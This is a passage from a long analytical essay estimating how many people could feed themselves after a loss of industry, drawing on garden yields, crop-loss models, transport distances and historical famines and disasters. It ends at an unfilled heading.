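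Clarke's team is probably too dismissive of gardens because it measures the harvest in money. A kilogram of potatoes costs little but provides about a third of the energy a person needs in a day. A family that grew potatoes and still spent as much in the shops as its neighbours may have eaten better than they did.

Plots seem to have mattered more outside the large cities. In a survey of nearly 3,000 mostly poor households in 2000 and 2001, FAO found that 53 percent of people in regional capitals ate too little, compared with 26 percent in villages. Only 46 percent of those in the capitals had plots, compared with 89 percent in the villages. The sample doesn't represent all of Russia, and villagers may have been better fed for other reasons too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's dacha gardens feed body and soul* mentions a study from the early 1990s in which gardens supplied 60 percent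 of the food in two small cities, Oryol and Gagarin. That share is far higher than in the national surveys, and the article doesn't explain how the study measured food.

Neither side of this dispute has shown that gardens replaced the ordinary food supply, because it never failed. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, farms and imports kept it adequate throughout the 1990s, and the food energy available per person was only 3 percent lower in 1999 than in 1992. Many regions subsidised bread, and some employers rented potato fields for their workers and drove them there.

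### Cuba after 1990

Cuba lost most of its foreign trade, and with it much of its fuel and fertilizer, when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Average energy intake fell from about 2,900 kilocalories a day in the late 1980s to around 1,900 in 1993. Adults lost weight, and about 50,000 people developed nerve damage that often affected their sight. Doctors linked the nerve damage partly to poor diets.

Cubans responded by planting vacant lots, and the government built *organopónicos*, compost-filled raised beds that can stand on rubble or poor soil. By the mid-2000s, urban farms produced roughly 4 million tonnes of vegetables a year, according to official figures. That is about 360 kilograms per person a year, or 245 kilocalories a day. The total includes market gardens around towns and may be inflated.

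Urban farms were still producing very little in 1994, so they can't have been what got Cubans through the worst years. Ration shops kept selling rice, beans and sugar, and by most estimates Cuba still imports more than half its food. The urban growers also had piped water in many places, and some bought seed.

### British and American wartime gardens

The Royal Horticultural Society's *Insights into our collections* says that Britain had 3.5 million allotments in 1943, which produced over a million tonnes of vegetables. The British Nutrition Foundation's *Dig for Victory* gives only 1.4 million allotments, up from 815,000, so the larger figure may include private gardens. A million tonnes shared among 48 million people is 57 grams per person per day. That is about 15 kilocalories if it was mixed vegetables, or nearly 40 if it was all potatoes.

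The same foundation says that Britain went from importing about 75 percent of its food to growing 75 percent of it by 1945. Even if this is right, gardens can explain only a small part of the change. Farmers ploughed up millions of acres of grassland and used far more tractors than before the war, and Britain kept importing wheat, meat and sugar. Not everyone who joined the Dig for Victory campaign was worried about hunger, either. The government's wartime survey of the campaign, reproduced by MOI Digital, found that nearly 24 percent of people who took on an allotment during the war regarded it as a pastime or hobby.

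American gardeners grew more per person. In 1943 some 20 million gardens produced about 7 million tonnes, often estimated at 40 percent of the country's fresh vegetables. That harvest works out to around 35 kilocalories a day for each American. Families preserved much of the crop at home, which took factory-made jars, rubber seals and a lot of fuel.

### Leningrad, Sarajevo and Ukraine

Leningrad shows what happens when the food runs out before gardeners can plant. German and Finnish forces cut the city's land links in September 1941. By late November the daily ration for children, office workers and dependants was 125 grams of poor-quality bread. Perhaps 800,000 civilians died during the siege, most of them in the first winter.

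Leningrad's survivors dug up parks and squares in the spring of 1942. By Soviet accounts, farms and gardens inside the siege lines harvested roughly 75,000 tonnes of vegetables that year. So many people had died or left by then that perhaps 700,000 remained, and the harvest provided each of them with about 75 kilocalories a day. Boats and lorries brought most of their other food across Lake Ladoga.

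People in besieged Sarajevo grew vegetables on balconies and in parks between 1992 and 1995. Nobody seems to have measured the harvest. United Nations aircraft flew in about 160,000 tonnes of supplies, mostly food, and few people starved.

Ukraine has the most productive household plots of any of these countries. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, households grew about 98 percent of its potatoes and 85 percent of its vegetables, and that spring the government urged people to plant more. The 2022 potato harvest was about 21 million tonnes. People eat perhaps 130 kilograms each a year, which provides 240 kilocalories a day, and animals eat much of the remainder. If people had eaten all the potatoes left after seed and storage losses, the crop would have given each of some 33 million people around 800 kilocalories a day.

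But villagers grew most of those potatoes, often on far more land than a city garden. Ukraine's large farms also kept using diesel and fertilizer to produce more grain than the country could eat, and aid agencies handed out seed potatoes.

| Case | Home-grown food per person per year | Energy per person per day | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, late 1990s | 70–105 kg potatoes, 50–70 kg vegetables | 160–245 kcal | Grain farms, imports, subsidised bread |
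| Cuba, mid-2000s | 360 kg vegetables, by official figures | 245 kcal | Imported food, rations, piped water |
| Britain, 1943 | 21 kg | 15–40 kcal | Mechanised farms, shipping, rationing |
| United States, 1943 | 53 kg | 35 kcal | Nearly all industry and farming |
| Leningrad, 1942 | 105 kg, including farms | 75 kcal | Flour brought across Lake Ladoga |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 130 kg potatoes | 240 kcal | Grain farms, fuel, shops, aid |

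### How large a potato plot does one person need?

Leafy vegetables can't replace grain, because a person would have to eat about 11 kilograms of cabbage a day to get 2,100 kilocalories. Potatoes are the obvious alternative in cool climates. A person living entirely on potatoes would need about 3.1 kilograms a day, or 1,144 kilograms a year, by FAO's conversion figure.

The UN's crop statistics put the world's average potato yield at about 22 tonnes per hectare, or 2.2 kilograms per square metre. Suppose that 15 percent of the crop rots in storage and that the gardener saves 0.2 kilograms per square metre to plant next year. Then:

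area = 1,144 / (2.2 × 0.85 − 0.2) ≈ 685 square metres

This is less than half the 1,700 square metres of maize that each person needed in the earlier smallholder example. But new gardeners without fertilizer would probably do worse than average. Russian growers harvested only about 10 tonnes per hectare in the 1990s. The last column of the table shows what a family of three would get from a typical Russian urban plot planted only with potatoes.

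| Potato yield per hectare | Land needed per person | Energy per person per day from 600 m² shared by three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 1,760 m² | 240 kcal |
| 22 tonnes | 685 m² | 610 kcal |
| 40 tonnes | 360 m² | 1,175 kcal |

Gardening also increases the amount of food people need. If it burns 150 kilocalories an hour more than resting, the 860 hours a year that Russian households worked would use 129,000 kilocalories. That is almost 40 percent of what their average of 780 square metres of land would produce if planted with potatoes at the Russian yield. The true share could be lower, because some of those hours were surely leisurely and a hungry family might work more efficiently.

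Potatoes provide enough protein and vitamin C but very little fat or vitamin A, and no vitamin B12. They are also prone to late blight, the disease that caused the Irish famine of the 1840s. In a wet summer without fungicide, a family with no other crop could lose nearly all of its harvest.

### Feeding a median-sized city

In *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) calculated how much land a city would need to feed itself if global trade stopped. They chose Palmerston North in New Zealand because its population of 91,800 is close to that of the median city in the world, about 85,000. Most of its residents live in detached houses. From aerial images of 96 randomly chosen properties, they estimated that an average house had 150 square metres of open ground suitable for crops. Including parks, school grounds, sports fields and golf courses nearly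 doubled the city's total growing area, to 730 hectares.

If residents planted three quarters of this land with peas, the crop that fed the most people per square metre, it would meet the energy and protein needs of 20.4 percent of the population. If they planted only a quarter, the share would be 6.8 percent. The rest would need at least 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city, plus 110 hectares of rapeseed to make diesel for the tractors. Scoop reports Boyd as saying that 80 percent of the city's food could come from within about a kilometre.

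The study describes a loss of trade, which is much milder than a loss of industry. It assumes that electricity and piped water continue, that growers have enough seed, that nobody steals the crops and that growers still get today's yields with fertilizer and pesticide. Boyd and Wilson also left out some things that would help, such as greenhouses, fruit trees, small animals and second harvests.

The garden yields look very high for people working by hand. An allowance of 156 square metres of potatoes per person implies about 72 tonnes per hectare, more than three times the world average. The peas would produce about 2,600 kilocalories per square metre, while a good farm crop of dried peas, at 4 tonnes per hectare, gives about 1,360. One possible reason for the difference is that the garden yields come from gross weights, which may include the pods. At the farm yield for peas, the land inside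 the city would feed about 11 percent of its people.

At 685 square metres each, as in the potato example, the people the city's gardens could not feed would need about 5,000 hectares outside it. This is still encouraging for a small city. If all the surrounding land were suitable, the fields would form a belt less than 2 kilometres wide, close enough to walk to. At the earlier rate of 60 days per person to dig a hectare by hand, 45,000 adults could dig this land in about a week, or somewhat longer where they had to break up turf.

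Large, dense cities have far less room. CUNY SPH's *Assessing the potential to scale up urban agriculture in the Global North* (2026) reports that 12 to 24 percent of the land in five cities, including New York, London and Paris, is physically suitable for growing food. New York has about 90 square metres of land per resident. Even if 24 percent of that were usable, each resident would have 22 square metres, which could grow enough potatoes to feed them for about 12 days a year at the world's average yield. Worldwide, towns and cities cover only about a tenth as much land as cereal crops need.

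### Getting to the first harvest

Gardeners in northern Europe plant early potatoes in spring and harvest them about three months later. If the power failed in October, the first crop would be eight or nine months away. Until then each person would need about 150 kilograms of grain or its equivalent, and almost no city household stores that much. Radishes and salad leaves are ready within weeks but contain hardly any energy.

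Planting 685 square metres takes about 137 kilograms of seed potatoes, enough to feed one person for six weeks. Palmerston North would need around 10,000 tonnes for its 5,000 hectares. Gardeners can plant more ground with the same stock by cutting each potato into pieces that have at least one bud, but hungry people would be tempted to eat their seed potatoes. Most shops sell vegetable seed in packets meant for hobby gardens, and many varieties are hybrids.

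Water could be just as hard to find. Crops may need 5 litres per square metre a day in dry weather, according to Boyd and Wilson, so one person's potato plot would need about 3,400 litres a day. That is 170 times the 20 litres a person needs each day for drinking and basic household use. Gardeners could manage without irrigation where summer rain is reliable, but not in Cairo or Karachi. Lead from old petrol also contaminates the soil in many cities, though this would be a minor worry for someone close to starvation.

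How many people a garden can feed also depends on the grower's skill. Boyd and Wilson cite expert growers who could feed one person from 113 square metres of Jerusalem artichokes and peas without fertilizer or pesticide, but they left this out of their main result because most residents would not have the skill. Fewer people may be learning it now, since Britain provides only 16 percent as much allotment land as it did in the 1950s.

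### Who could live from a garden?

The households most likely to feed themselves from a garden are those in villages and small towns that already garden, have reliable rain and can get at least 700 square metres of land per person. A rural Russian family of three with the median plot of 1,500 square metres has somewhat too little, at 500 square metres per person. It could grow about 600 kilocalories per person per day at 1990s yields, or 1,500 at world average yields. It might be able to feed itself if it also had some hens, a cow on common pasture and the use of a neighbour's spare field.

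These households would add little to a count of people who could feed themselves, because FAO's count of farms already includes many of their plots, especially in Russia. Many more people could use a garden to improve a diet of stored or home-grown grain. A hundred grams of cabbage or kale a day provides only 20 to 50 kilocalories but enough vitamin C to prevent scurvy.

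## Who would go hungry first if power and supply chains failed?

People in large cities would probably go hungry first, within days or weeks, along with people in dry countries that import most of their food. Yields would fall most in the mechanised farming regions of Europe and the Americas, but farmers there grow far more than they eat. In the first year, people's distance from stored food would probably matter more than the fall in yields.

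### Estimating yields without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated yield losses by comparing places that use many industrial inputs with places that use few. They used a world grid of cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they recorded the yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat, the climate and soil, the nitrogen and pesticide that farmers applied, the share of cropland under irrigation and whether farmers used machines. They then fitted this formula separately to each crop:

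ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticide + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machines + climate and soil terms

The numbers b₁ to b₄ measure how much yields tend to rise with each input where climate and soil are similar. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the yield, losing an input multiplies the yield by a fixed fraction. For wheat, cutting nitrogen use from the highest level in the data to the lowest leaves 55 percent of the yield, and the same cut for pesticide leaves 61 percent. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34 percent, of its yield.

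The researchers then reduced the inputs in two phases and used the formula to predict the new yields.

| Input | First year | After stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | As now | None |
| Nitrogen fertilizer | About 12% of normal use | None |
| Pesticide | About a tenth of normal use or less | None |
| Manure | Only from working cattle, about 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare | The same |
| Irrigation | Only where water flows without electric or diesel pumps | The same |

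The world's diesel stocks, about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, would keep farm machines running for the first year, since farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. But farmers would need to get about three quarters of all the diesel, ahead of armies, hospitals and lorries.

### Which crops and regions would lose most?

| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss after stocks run out |
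|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybean does well at first because it takes nitrogen from the air, but its yield drops once the machines stop. Rice loses almost as much of its yield in the first year as it does later.

Moersdorf and colleagues predict average losses of about 26 percent in Africa and 32 percent in Asia, with little difference between the two phases. Losses would rise from about 25 percent in the first phase to 44 percent in the second in Europe and South America, and from about 30 to 48 percent in North America and Oceania. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75 percent.

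The model fits the data fairly well. The researchers held back a fifth of the cells to test it, and its McFadden's ρ² ranged from 0.32 for soybean to 0.47 for maize. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 count as an excellent fit. But a good fit doesn't show that removing an input would have the predicted effect. Farmers with tractors tend to have better seed, roads and credit, so the estimated effect of tractors may include the effects of all of these. The model also predicts that rice would yield over 10 percent more without pesticide, which suggests that some of its other estimates could be misleading too.

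Other weaknesses make the losses look too small. The model leaves out seed, farmers' skill and the supply of hand tools, and the researchers think most of the missing factors would make the losses larger. An earlier study that relied on pre-industrial yields put the loss at 60 percent. The input data date from about 2005 to 2015, so they don't include much of the recent growth in machine use in Asia.

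The African result is the most reassuring but also the least certain, because pesticide and machinery data were missing for much of the continent and the model predicts low yields poorly. The 26 percent loss is also higher than the 10 to 17 percent estimated earlier for African maize growers who use fertilizer. One likely reason is that the average gives more weight to places with large harvests, such as Egypt's irrigated fields and South Africa's mechanised farms.

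### Why a smaller loss can be more dangerous

A person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year for energy. The United States harvests roughly 1,300 kilograms of cereals per person, so after a 48 percent loss it would still have about 680. Sub-Saharan Africa harvests perhaps 140, and a 26 percent loss would leave about 105. Cassava, yams and other crops now fill much of the gap, but many families have nothing to spare.

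Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled*, accepted the 60 percent fall in yields and still concluded that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. They estimated carrying capacity, not how many people would get food in time.

### How far people live from their crops

Most people live too far from the crops they now eat to fetch enough of them on foot. Kinnunen, Guillaume and colleagues (2020), in *Local food crop production can fulfil demand for less than one-third*, calculated how far food would have to travel if the world shared out its harvest to keep distances short. Depending on the crop, only 11 to 28 percent of people could meet their demand from within 100 kilometres, while 26 to 64 percent would need supplies from more than 1,000 kilometres away.

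Wheat, barley and rye would have to travel furthest, at 3,800 kilometres for the average person. Most of Europe and North America could get these grains from within 500 kilometres, but the distance could reach 5,000 kilometres in nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa. Maize grows in more places, so three quarters of people could get it from within 1,000 kilometres.

The share of people who could eat without transport may be higher than these figures of 11 to 28 percent. Kinnunen and colleagues treated each crop separately, so a Ugandan village with plenty of cassava would still count as short of wheat. They also left out potatoes, meat and milk. Stefan Siebert, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen press release that transport restrictions could cause hunger or force people to change their diets. However, the study uses current yields. If yields halved, many people would have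 to look much further for the same amount of food.

A thousand kilometres is too far to carry grain on foot. A porter who carries 30 kilograms, walks 25 kilometres a day and eats 0.8 kilograms of grain a day would eat about 6 kilograms of his load on a trip of 100 kilometres and back. On a trip of about 470 kilometres each way, he would eat all of it. Boats can carry grain much further, which is why Rome could live partly on wheat from Egypt.

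Feeding a large city by cart would be possible but very hard to arrange quickly. A city of 10 million needs 2.2 million tonnes of grain a year. If farmers could spare half a tonne per hectare and crops covered half the land, the city would need all the spare grain from within about 170 kilometres. Moving it in half-tonne loads at 20 kilometres a day would take about 130,000 ox carts working every day of the year, and few large cities have any ox carts.

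### How a power cut would reach American shops

The United States stores more food per person than most countries, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). Much of it is grain in silos, often hundreds of kilometres from the people who would need it.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how a long power cut would affect the food supply. The model links the grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and workers, all of which the food system needs. A failure in one can spread to the others. For example, a filling station without power can't pump diesel, so lorries stop even if the station's underground tanks are full.

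The outcome depends heavily on how long the power is off. After a severe cyberattack that cut power for weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if people shared food fairly. If a nuclear electromagnetic pulse hit most of the mainland and recovery took a year, there could be a famine.

Blouin and colleagues checked their model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, which is a useful test but a limited one, because those blackouts lasted days rather than months and the rest of the world still had power. A loss of industry would be worse than either American scenario because the power would never come back.

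### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

William Forstchen's novel *One Second After* popularized the claim that nine out of ten Americans would die within a year of an electromagnetic pulse. At a hearing in 2008, before the novel was published, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the book and asked William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had set up to study the threat, whether the figure was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the correct range, because the United States could probably support about 30 million people as a mostly rural economy.

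Campaigners later attributed the figure to the commission itself, although its main public reports don't seem to contain a calculation of it. The figure appears to rest on Graham's comparison with an earlier rural America. The country had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have supported more. Settlers had not yet ploughed most of the Great Plains, and American farmers were exporting food. In theory, about half of today's US cereal harvest would meet the calorie needs of a billion people.

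This doesn't show that 90 percent is too high. Most deaths in the first year would come from food, clean water and medicine failing to reach people, and the size of the harvest is a poor guide to that. Whether a pulse would cause such a long blackout is also disputed. A 2019 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, found that a single detonation could black out several states but would probably damage few large transformers. The 90 percent figure is best treated as one expert's guess about a very severe case.

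### A likely order of hunger

The table gives a rough order in which groups would run short, assuming that the power failed everywhere at once. The timings are guesses.

| Group | What fails first | When hunger probably starts |
|---|---|---|
| People in large cities | Deliveries, piped water and cash machines | Days to weeks |
| People in dry countries that import their food | Desalinated or pumped water, then grain ships | Weeks to a few months |
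| People in mechanised farming regions | Shops at first, then fuel for tractors | Months in the towns, a year or more on the farms |
| Smallholders who use many inputs | Pumps and fertilizer | After the first poor harvest |
| Farmers who use few inputs | The market where they top up their own grain | The next lean season or drought |

City residents would go hungry first because they have the least food of their own, though some cities would last much longer than others. The world's food reserves would feed everyone for about 4 to 7 months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, but more than half of the stored grain is in China. People in a Chinese city next to a state granary might eat for a year if officials opened it and residents could cook the grain.

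In the Gulf states, thirst would kill people before hunger did. Qatar and Kuwait get nearly all their drinking water from desalination plants. Egypt has the Nile, but it imports roughly half its wheat and many of its farmers use diesel pumps to lift water onto their fields.

The order of the last three groups could easily change with the time of year. Farmers who use few inputs come last because many would lose little of their next harvest, but those whose grain had already run out would go hungry almost at once. Within every group, people who live on wages would generally run out of food before people with stored grain, as happened in the Bengal famine.

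### Were remote people safer after Hurricane Maria?

Living far from a city delays help, though people there may be more used to managing alone. Hurricane Maria, which wrecked Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, is a partial test of how much distance matters. In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households, which they had grouped by travel time to the nearest city of at least 50,000 people.

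After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, remote households went longest without electricity, water and phone coverage. In the most remote group, 83 percent had no power for the rest of the year. Yet Kishore and colleagues found no large or significant link between remoteness and the death rate.

That result is weak evidence either way. The households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane, or about five for each of the eight levels of remoteness, so the survey could have missed even a large difference. The small number of deaths is also why its estimate of 4,645 excess deaths ranged from 793 to 8,498.

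Death certificates provide a larger sample. In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) compared deaths in the six months or so after the hurricane with deaths in the same months a year earlier. They counted 12 percent more deaths among urban residents and 7 percent more among rural ones. Urban deaths would still have risen more even if all the extra certificates with no recorded residence belonged to rural people. But many people left the island, and the counts don't allow for differences in how many left each area.

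Cowan and colleagues also found that neighbourhoods with more old people, blocks of flats and households without a car were more likely to have high death rates from chronic disease after the hurricane. This fits the survey, in which families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. Few people starved, because ships and aircraft kept bringing food.

We can't learn much from Puerto Rico about remote people who grow their own food, because even its most remote households are on a small island and most of them shop at supermarkets. A remote mining town or Arctic settlement that depends on deliveries would probably be worse off than a village near a city, as long as the village had its own fields and wasn't overrun.

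### Leaving the city to find food

City people have often gone to the countryside for food, and many have survived because of it. In the western Netherlands, a rail strike in September 1944 and a German ban on food shipments cut supplies to the cities, and then ice closed the canals. By early 1945 the official ration in Amsterdam was sometimes below 500 kilocalories a day. Hundreds of thousands of people walked or cycled to farms, some more than 100 kilometres away, to buy potatoes and grain or trade linen and jewellery for them. Relief committees also sent tens of thousands of children to farming areas.

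The Dutch famine killed about 20,000 of the more than 4 million people in the affected region. Distances were short, farmers in the north and east still had food, and some rations kept coming. Allied aircraft dropped food in the last days of the war, and liberation came in May. Few of these advantages would exist after a worldwide failure.

Far more people left Russia's cities after 1917, and over a longer period. Petrograd's population fell from about 2.3 million in 1917 to about 700,000 in 1920, and Moscow's fell by roughly half. Some of the missing residents had died or joined the army, but many had gone back to villages where they had relatives and could claim a share of the land. Others became "bagmen", who carried sacks of flour to the cities by train and sold them illegally.

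In Russia, people in the countryside eventually went hungry too. Drought and grain seizures led to a famine in 1921 and 1922 that killed around 5 million people, many of them in the grain-growing villages along the Volga.

Russia in 1917 had about five villagers for every townsperson. The world now has about 0.7, by countries' own definitions of urban and rural, so villages could take in a much smaller share of townspeople. Malawi still has close to five villagers per townsperson, and many of its townspeople have family in a village, but the villages have little food to spare.

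Newcomers could be more useful in places that now rely on tractors. A maize farm of 190 hectares, about the average size of an American farm, would need around 190 couples with hoes to prepare its land in a month. In a normal year it produces roughly 2,000 tonnes, enough to feed those 380 people for over twenty years if it didn't spoil. They could stay until the next harvest only if the power failed before the grain left the farm.

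## How many people in all could feed themselves?

After a loss of industry, about 500 million people could probably feed themselves through the first season, and about 360 million in later years. No published source gives these totals, which come from multiplying the counts, survey shares and yield losses in the earlier sections. They are very uncertain, and the estimate for later years ranges from 65 million people in the low case to about 900 million in the high case.

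### Published estimates

Rodriguez comes closest to a published answer. She starts with 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers and expects at least 10 percent of them, or 100 to 200 million people, to have the skills and supplies to keep growing food after a collapse. Her scenario begins with the death of half of humanity, so her final estimate is more than 50 million.

Neither the 1 to 2 billion nor the 10 percent comes from a count of subsistence farmers. Rodriguez's main source for the number of farmers is FAO's *The economic lives of smallholder farmers*, which says that about two thirds of the developing world's 3 billion rural people live in small farm households. That is about 2 billion people, many of whom buy much of their food. She also cites a figure that 26.7 percent of the world's population, which would be over 2 billion people, gets its income from agriculture. This looks like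 a share of workers, or about 900 million people, since FAO puts agriculture at 26.6 percent of world employment in 2021.

Rodriguez gives no source for the 10 percent. It is her own expectation, and she means it as a minimum.

Rodriguez also estimates that subsistence farming could support a population in the low billions in the long run, possibly as many as three billion. The three billion figure comes from *Overpopulation Is Not the Problem*, a New York Times opinion piece from September 2013 by the geographer Erle Ellis. He wrote that farming before modern industry might at its peak have sustained "as many as three billion people in poverty on near-vegetarian diets". Rodriguez reports this fairly, but she doesn't mention the poverty.

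Ellis doesn't show how he reached three billion, and he was arguing that humans have no fixed carrying capacity. He also put the limit for prehistoric hunter-gatherers at about 100 million, roughly 16 times the 6.1 million in the model discussed earlier. His figures are best treated as an expert's rough guesses.

An estimate in the low billions has some historical support. About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1913, when the first large factory for synthetic nitrogen fertilizer opened in Germany. Farming already relied partly on industry, since some farmers used nitrate mined in Chile, and steamships and railways carried grain to the cities. But most people ate food grown in fields that had never received factory-made nitrogen. Farmers in 1913 also had ploughs, working animals and a lifetime of practice, which most people now lack.

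### Combining the factors

A household has to pass the food, input and water tests together, so the calculation for each group is:

people in the group × share with enough food now × share who would still have enough without inputs × share with water that needs no power

The estimate for farmers starts with the 2.05 to 2.75 billion people on farms of every size, which is the earlier range for small farms plus the 350 million people on farms above 2 hectares. The surveys suggest that between a fifth and a half of farming households grow enough staple food.

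The share of households that could still feed themselves after a fall in yields depends on how much they grow now relative to their needs. If yields fall by 45 percent, a household still has enough only if it now grows at least 1.8 times what it needs. No survey shows how many households grow that much, but farm sizes give a hint. About 27 percent of the world's farms are larger than 1 hectare and 15 percent are larger than 2, so just over half of the farms above 1 hectare are more than twice that size.

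If surpluses follow a similar pattern, about half of the households that grow enough now could lose half their harvest and still have enough. The calculation therefore assumes that if 55 percent of the yield remains, 55 percent of these households still have enough. This may slightly overestimate the number, because larger farms tend to produce less per hectare.

In the first season, the central case uses a 30 percent yield loss, close to the model results for Africa and Asia. The high case uses 15 percent, as on African farms that lose only their fertilizer, and the low case uses 40 percent, somewhat worse than Sri Lanka's fall of a third. In later years, the losses are 30 percent in the high case, 45 percent in the central case and 60 percent in the low case.

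The low case for water includes only people whose current water source needs no power. The central and high cases also include guesses of how many other people could walk to a river, pond or open well.

| Factor for farming households | First season (low / central / high) | Later years (low / central / high) |
|---|---|---|
| People on farms | 2.05 / 2.35 / 2.75 billion | 2.05 / 2.35 / 2.75 billion |
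| Grow enough now | 20 / 35 / 50% | 20 / 35 / 50% |
| Would still grow enough without inputs | 60 / 70 / 85% | 40 / 55 / 70% |
| Have water that needs no power | 40 / 80 / 90% | 35 / 75 / 90% |

In the central case for the first season, this gives 2.35 billion × 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 461 million people.

The other groups add little to the total. There are about 200 million herders, not counting most herding families who also farm, and 11 to 25 percent of these herders have enough animals to live with little trade. Without pumps and veterinary drugs, 55 to 90 percent of that group could still feed themselves in the first season and 35 to 80 percent later. These last two ranges are guesses at the combined effect of both losses.

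Fishing is harder to add because nobody can live on fish alone and many fishing families are already in the farm count. Without fuel, small-scale fishing would supply enough food energy for about 17 million people, falling to 8 million as nets wore out. The low case includes none of this, the central case half and the high case all of it. The estimate adds nothing for household gardens because the farm count already includes many of the larger plots and city gardens supply too little food energy.

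| Group (millions of people) | First season: low | Central | High | Later years: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 98 | 461 | 1,052 | 57 | 339 | 866 |
| Herders | 12 | 25 | 45 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Fishers | 0 | 8 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Foragers | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Total | 110 | 494 | 1,114 | 65 | 363 | 914 |

In later years, 3 percent of people on farms could feed themselves in the low case, 14 percent in the central case and 31 percent in the high case. Rodriguez's 10 percent is therefore a reasonable guess, but probably not a safe minimum.

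The first-season totals assume each household has enough grain to last until the next harvest, so they would be lower if the power failed in the lean season. The totals leave out looting, requisition, epidemics and severe droughts, all of which would lower them. They also assume every household has working tools or a neighbour who can replace them.

Sharing food would raise the total. After a 45 percent fall in yields and a 15 percent loss in storage, small farms' crops would still contain enough energy for 1.6 billion people if those farms grow 16 percent of the world's crops, as FAO estimates, or about 3.3 billion if they grow one-third, the share given in Our World in Data's *Smallholders produce one-third of the world's food*. These figures include crops now fed to animals, and they assume that farms with a surplus give or trade away everything they don't eat. Even so, villages that shared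 well could keep far more people alive than the 363 million in the central case.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the factors gives the right total only if they are unrelated. In practice they are correlated, so the true total could be higher or lower than the product.

Suppose that 40 percent of households in a district grow enough food and half use no bought inputs. If the two were unrelated, 20 percent of households would do both. But households that can't afford fertilizer often have the smallest plots and the least food to spare. If only one in ten of the households without bought inputs grew enough, the share doing both would be just 5 percent. At a time when 842 million people were chronically hungry, FAO noted that more than 70 percent of food-insecure people lived in rural areas of developing countries. Many of them were subsistence producers or badly paid farm labourers.

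But households with a surplus often use a lot of fertilizer. Many of them, especially in China, would still have enough grain without it, so excluding everyone who uses fertilizer would make the estimate far too low.

The central case may also be too low for China, because it applies the same percentages everywhere and the surveys behind them don't cover China. It implies that only 19 percent of people on Chinese farms would still grow enough in later years. If the true share were 60 percent, which seems possible given the average size of a Chinese farm, the total would rise by nearly 140 million. Reaching that share would require older farmers to dig and weed by hand, and to find or save usable seed.

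Whether a household could feed itself is also correlated with whether it would have water. In much of Bangladesh and eastern India, good rainfall and shallow groundwater support crops and keep hand pumps working, so the same households would tend to have both food and water. In Punjab, a farm with a large surplus may depend on an electric pump for both irrigation and drinking water. Surveys rarely record a household's harvest, fertilizer and water source together, so there is no good way to correct the total for these correlations.

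### Which factor matters most?

The share of farming households that currently grow enough food has the largest effect on the total. The table starts from the central case of 339 million farmers in later years and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor changed | Farmers at the low value | Farmers at the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow enough now | 194 million | 485 million | 291 million |
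| Have water that needs no power | 158 million | 407 million | 249 million |
| Would still grow enough without inputs | 247 million | 432 million | 185 million |
| People on farms | 296 million | 397 million | 101 million |

A better count of the world's farmers would therefore improve the estimate less than a good survey of how much Indian and Chinese households grow and eat. Water has a large effect mainly because the low case assumes that nobody would walk to a new source. That assumption is hard to believe in wet regions, where most people would find a pond or river within a few hours.

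The low total would occur only if every factor were at its worst value at once, and the high total only if every factor were at its best. If the errors in the factors are unrelated, the total for later years is more likely to be between about 200 and 700 million people.

### The argument that everyone could eat

Cole and colleagues argue that farming without industry could feed everyone, though they estimate that yields would be 60 percent lower than today's. They based this estimate on historical yields and later gains. Japan's rice yield in 1870 was about 40 percent below the world average in 2000, and the US wheat yield in 1860 was about 70 percent below it.

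Cole and colleagues then looked for ways to make up the loss. People would stop feeding edible crops to livestock and turning them into biofuel. They would halve the share of food lost after harvest, now about 35 percent, by harvesting more carefully and wasting less at home. Farmers would plant beans among their other crops to supply nitrogen, and spread human waste and wood ash on the fields. With these changes, the researchers calculate that the harvest would meet 115 percent of human needs.

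That margin may be too generous. Cole and colleagues put current production at 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food a year. A 60 percent fall would leave 1.52 billion tonnes, and losses, even if halved, would reduce this to 1.25 billion. At 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, that would provide about 1,860 kilocalories a day for each of the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, less than the 2,100 they needed. They don't show every step, so they may have treated losses differently. But the 60 percent fall in yields may also be too large. With a 45 percent fall, the same calculation gives about 2,550 kilocalories.

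To feed people "several times over", Cole and colleagues rely on further measures, including fishing from wind-powered ships and extracting calories from crop residues. Farmers could also expand their fields by cutting a ring of bark from forest trees to kill them, then burning the dead wood. Cole and colleagues estimate that harvests would meet 380 percent of needs if farmers cleared all the world's forests, but regard this as a last resort because of the smoke and the harm to wildlife.

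### Moving people to the food

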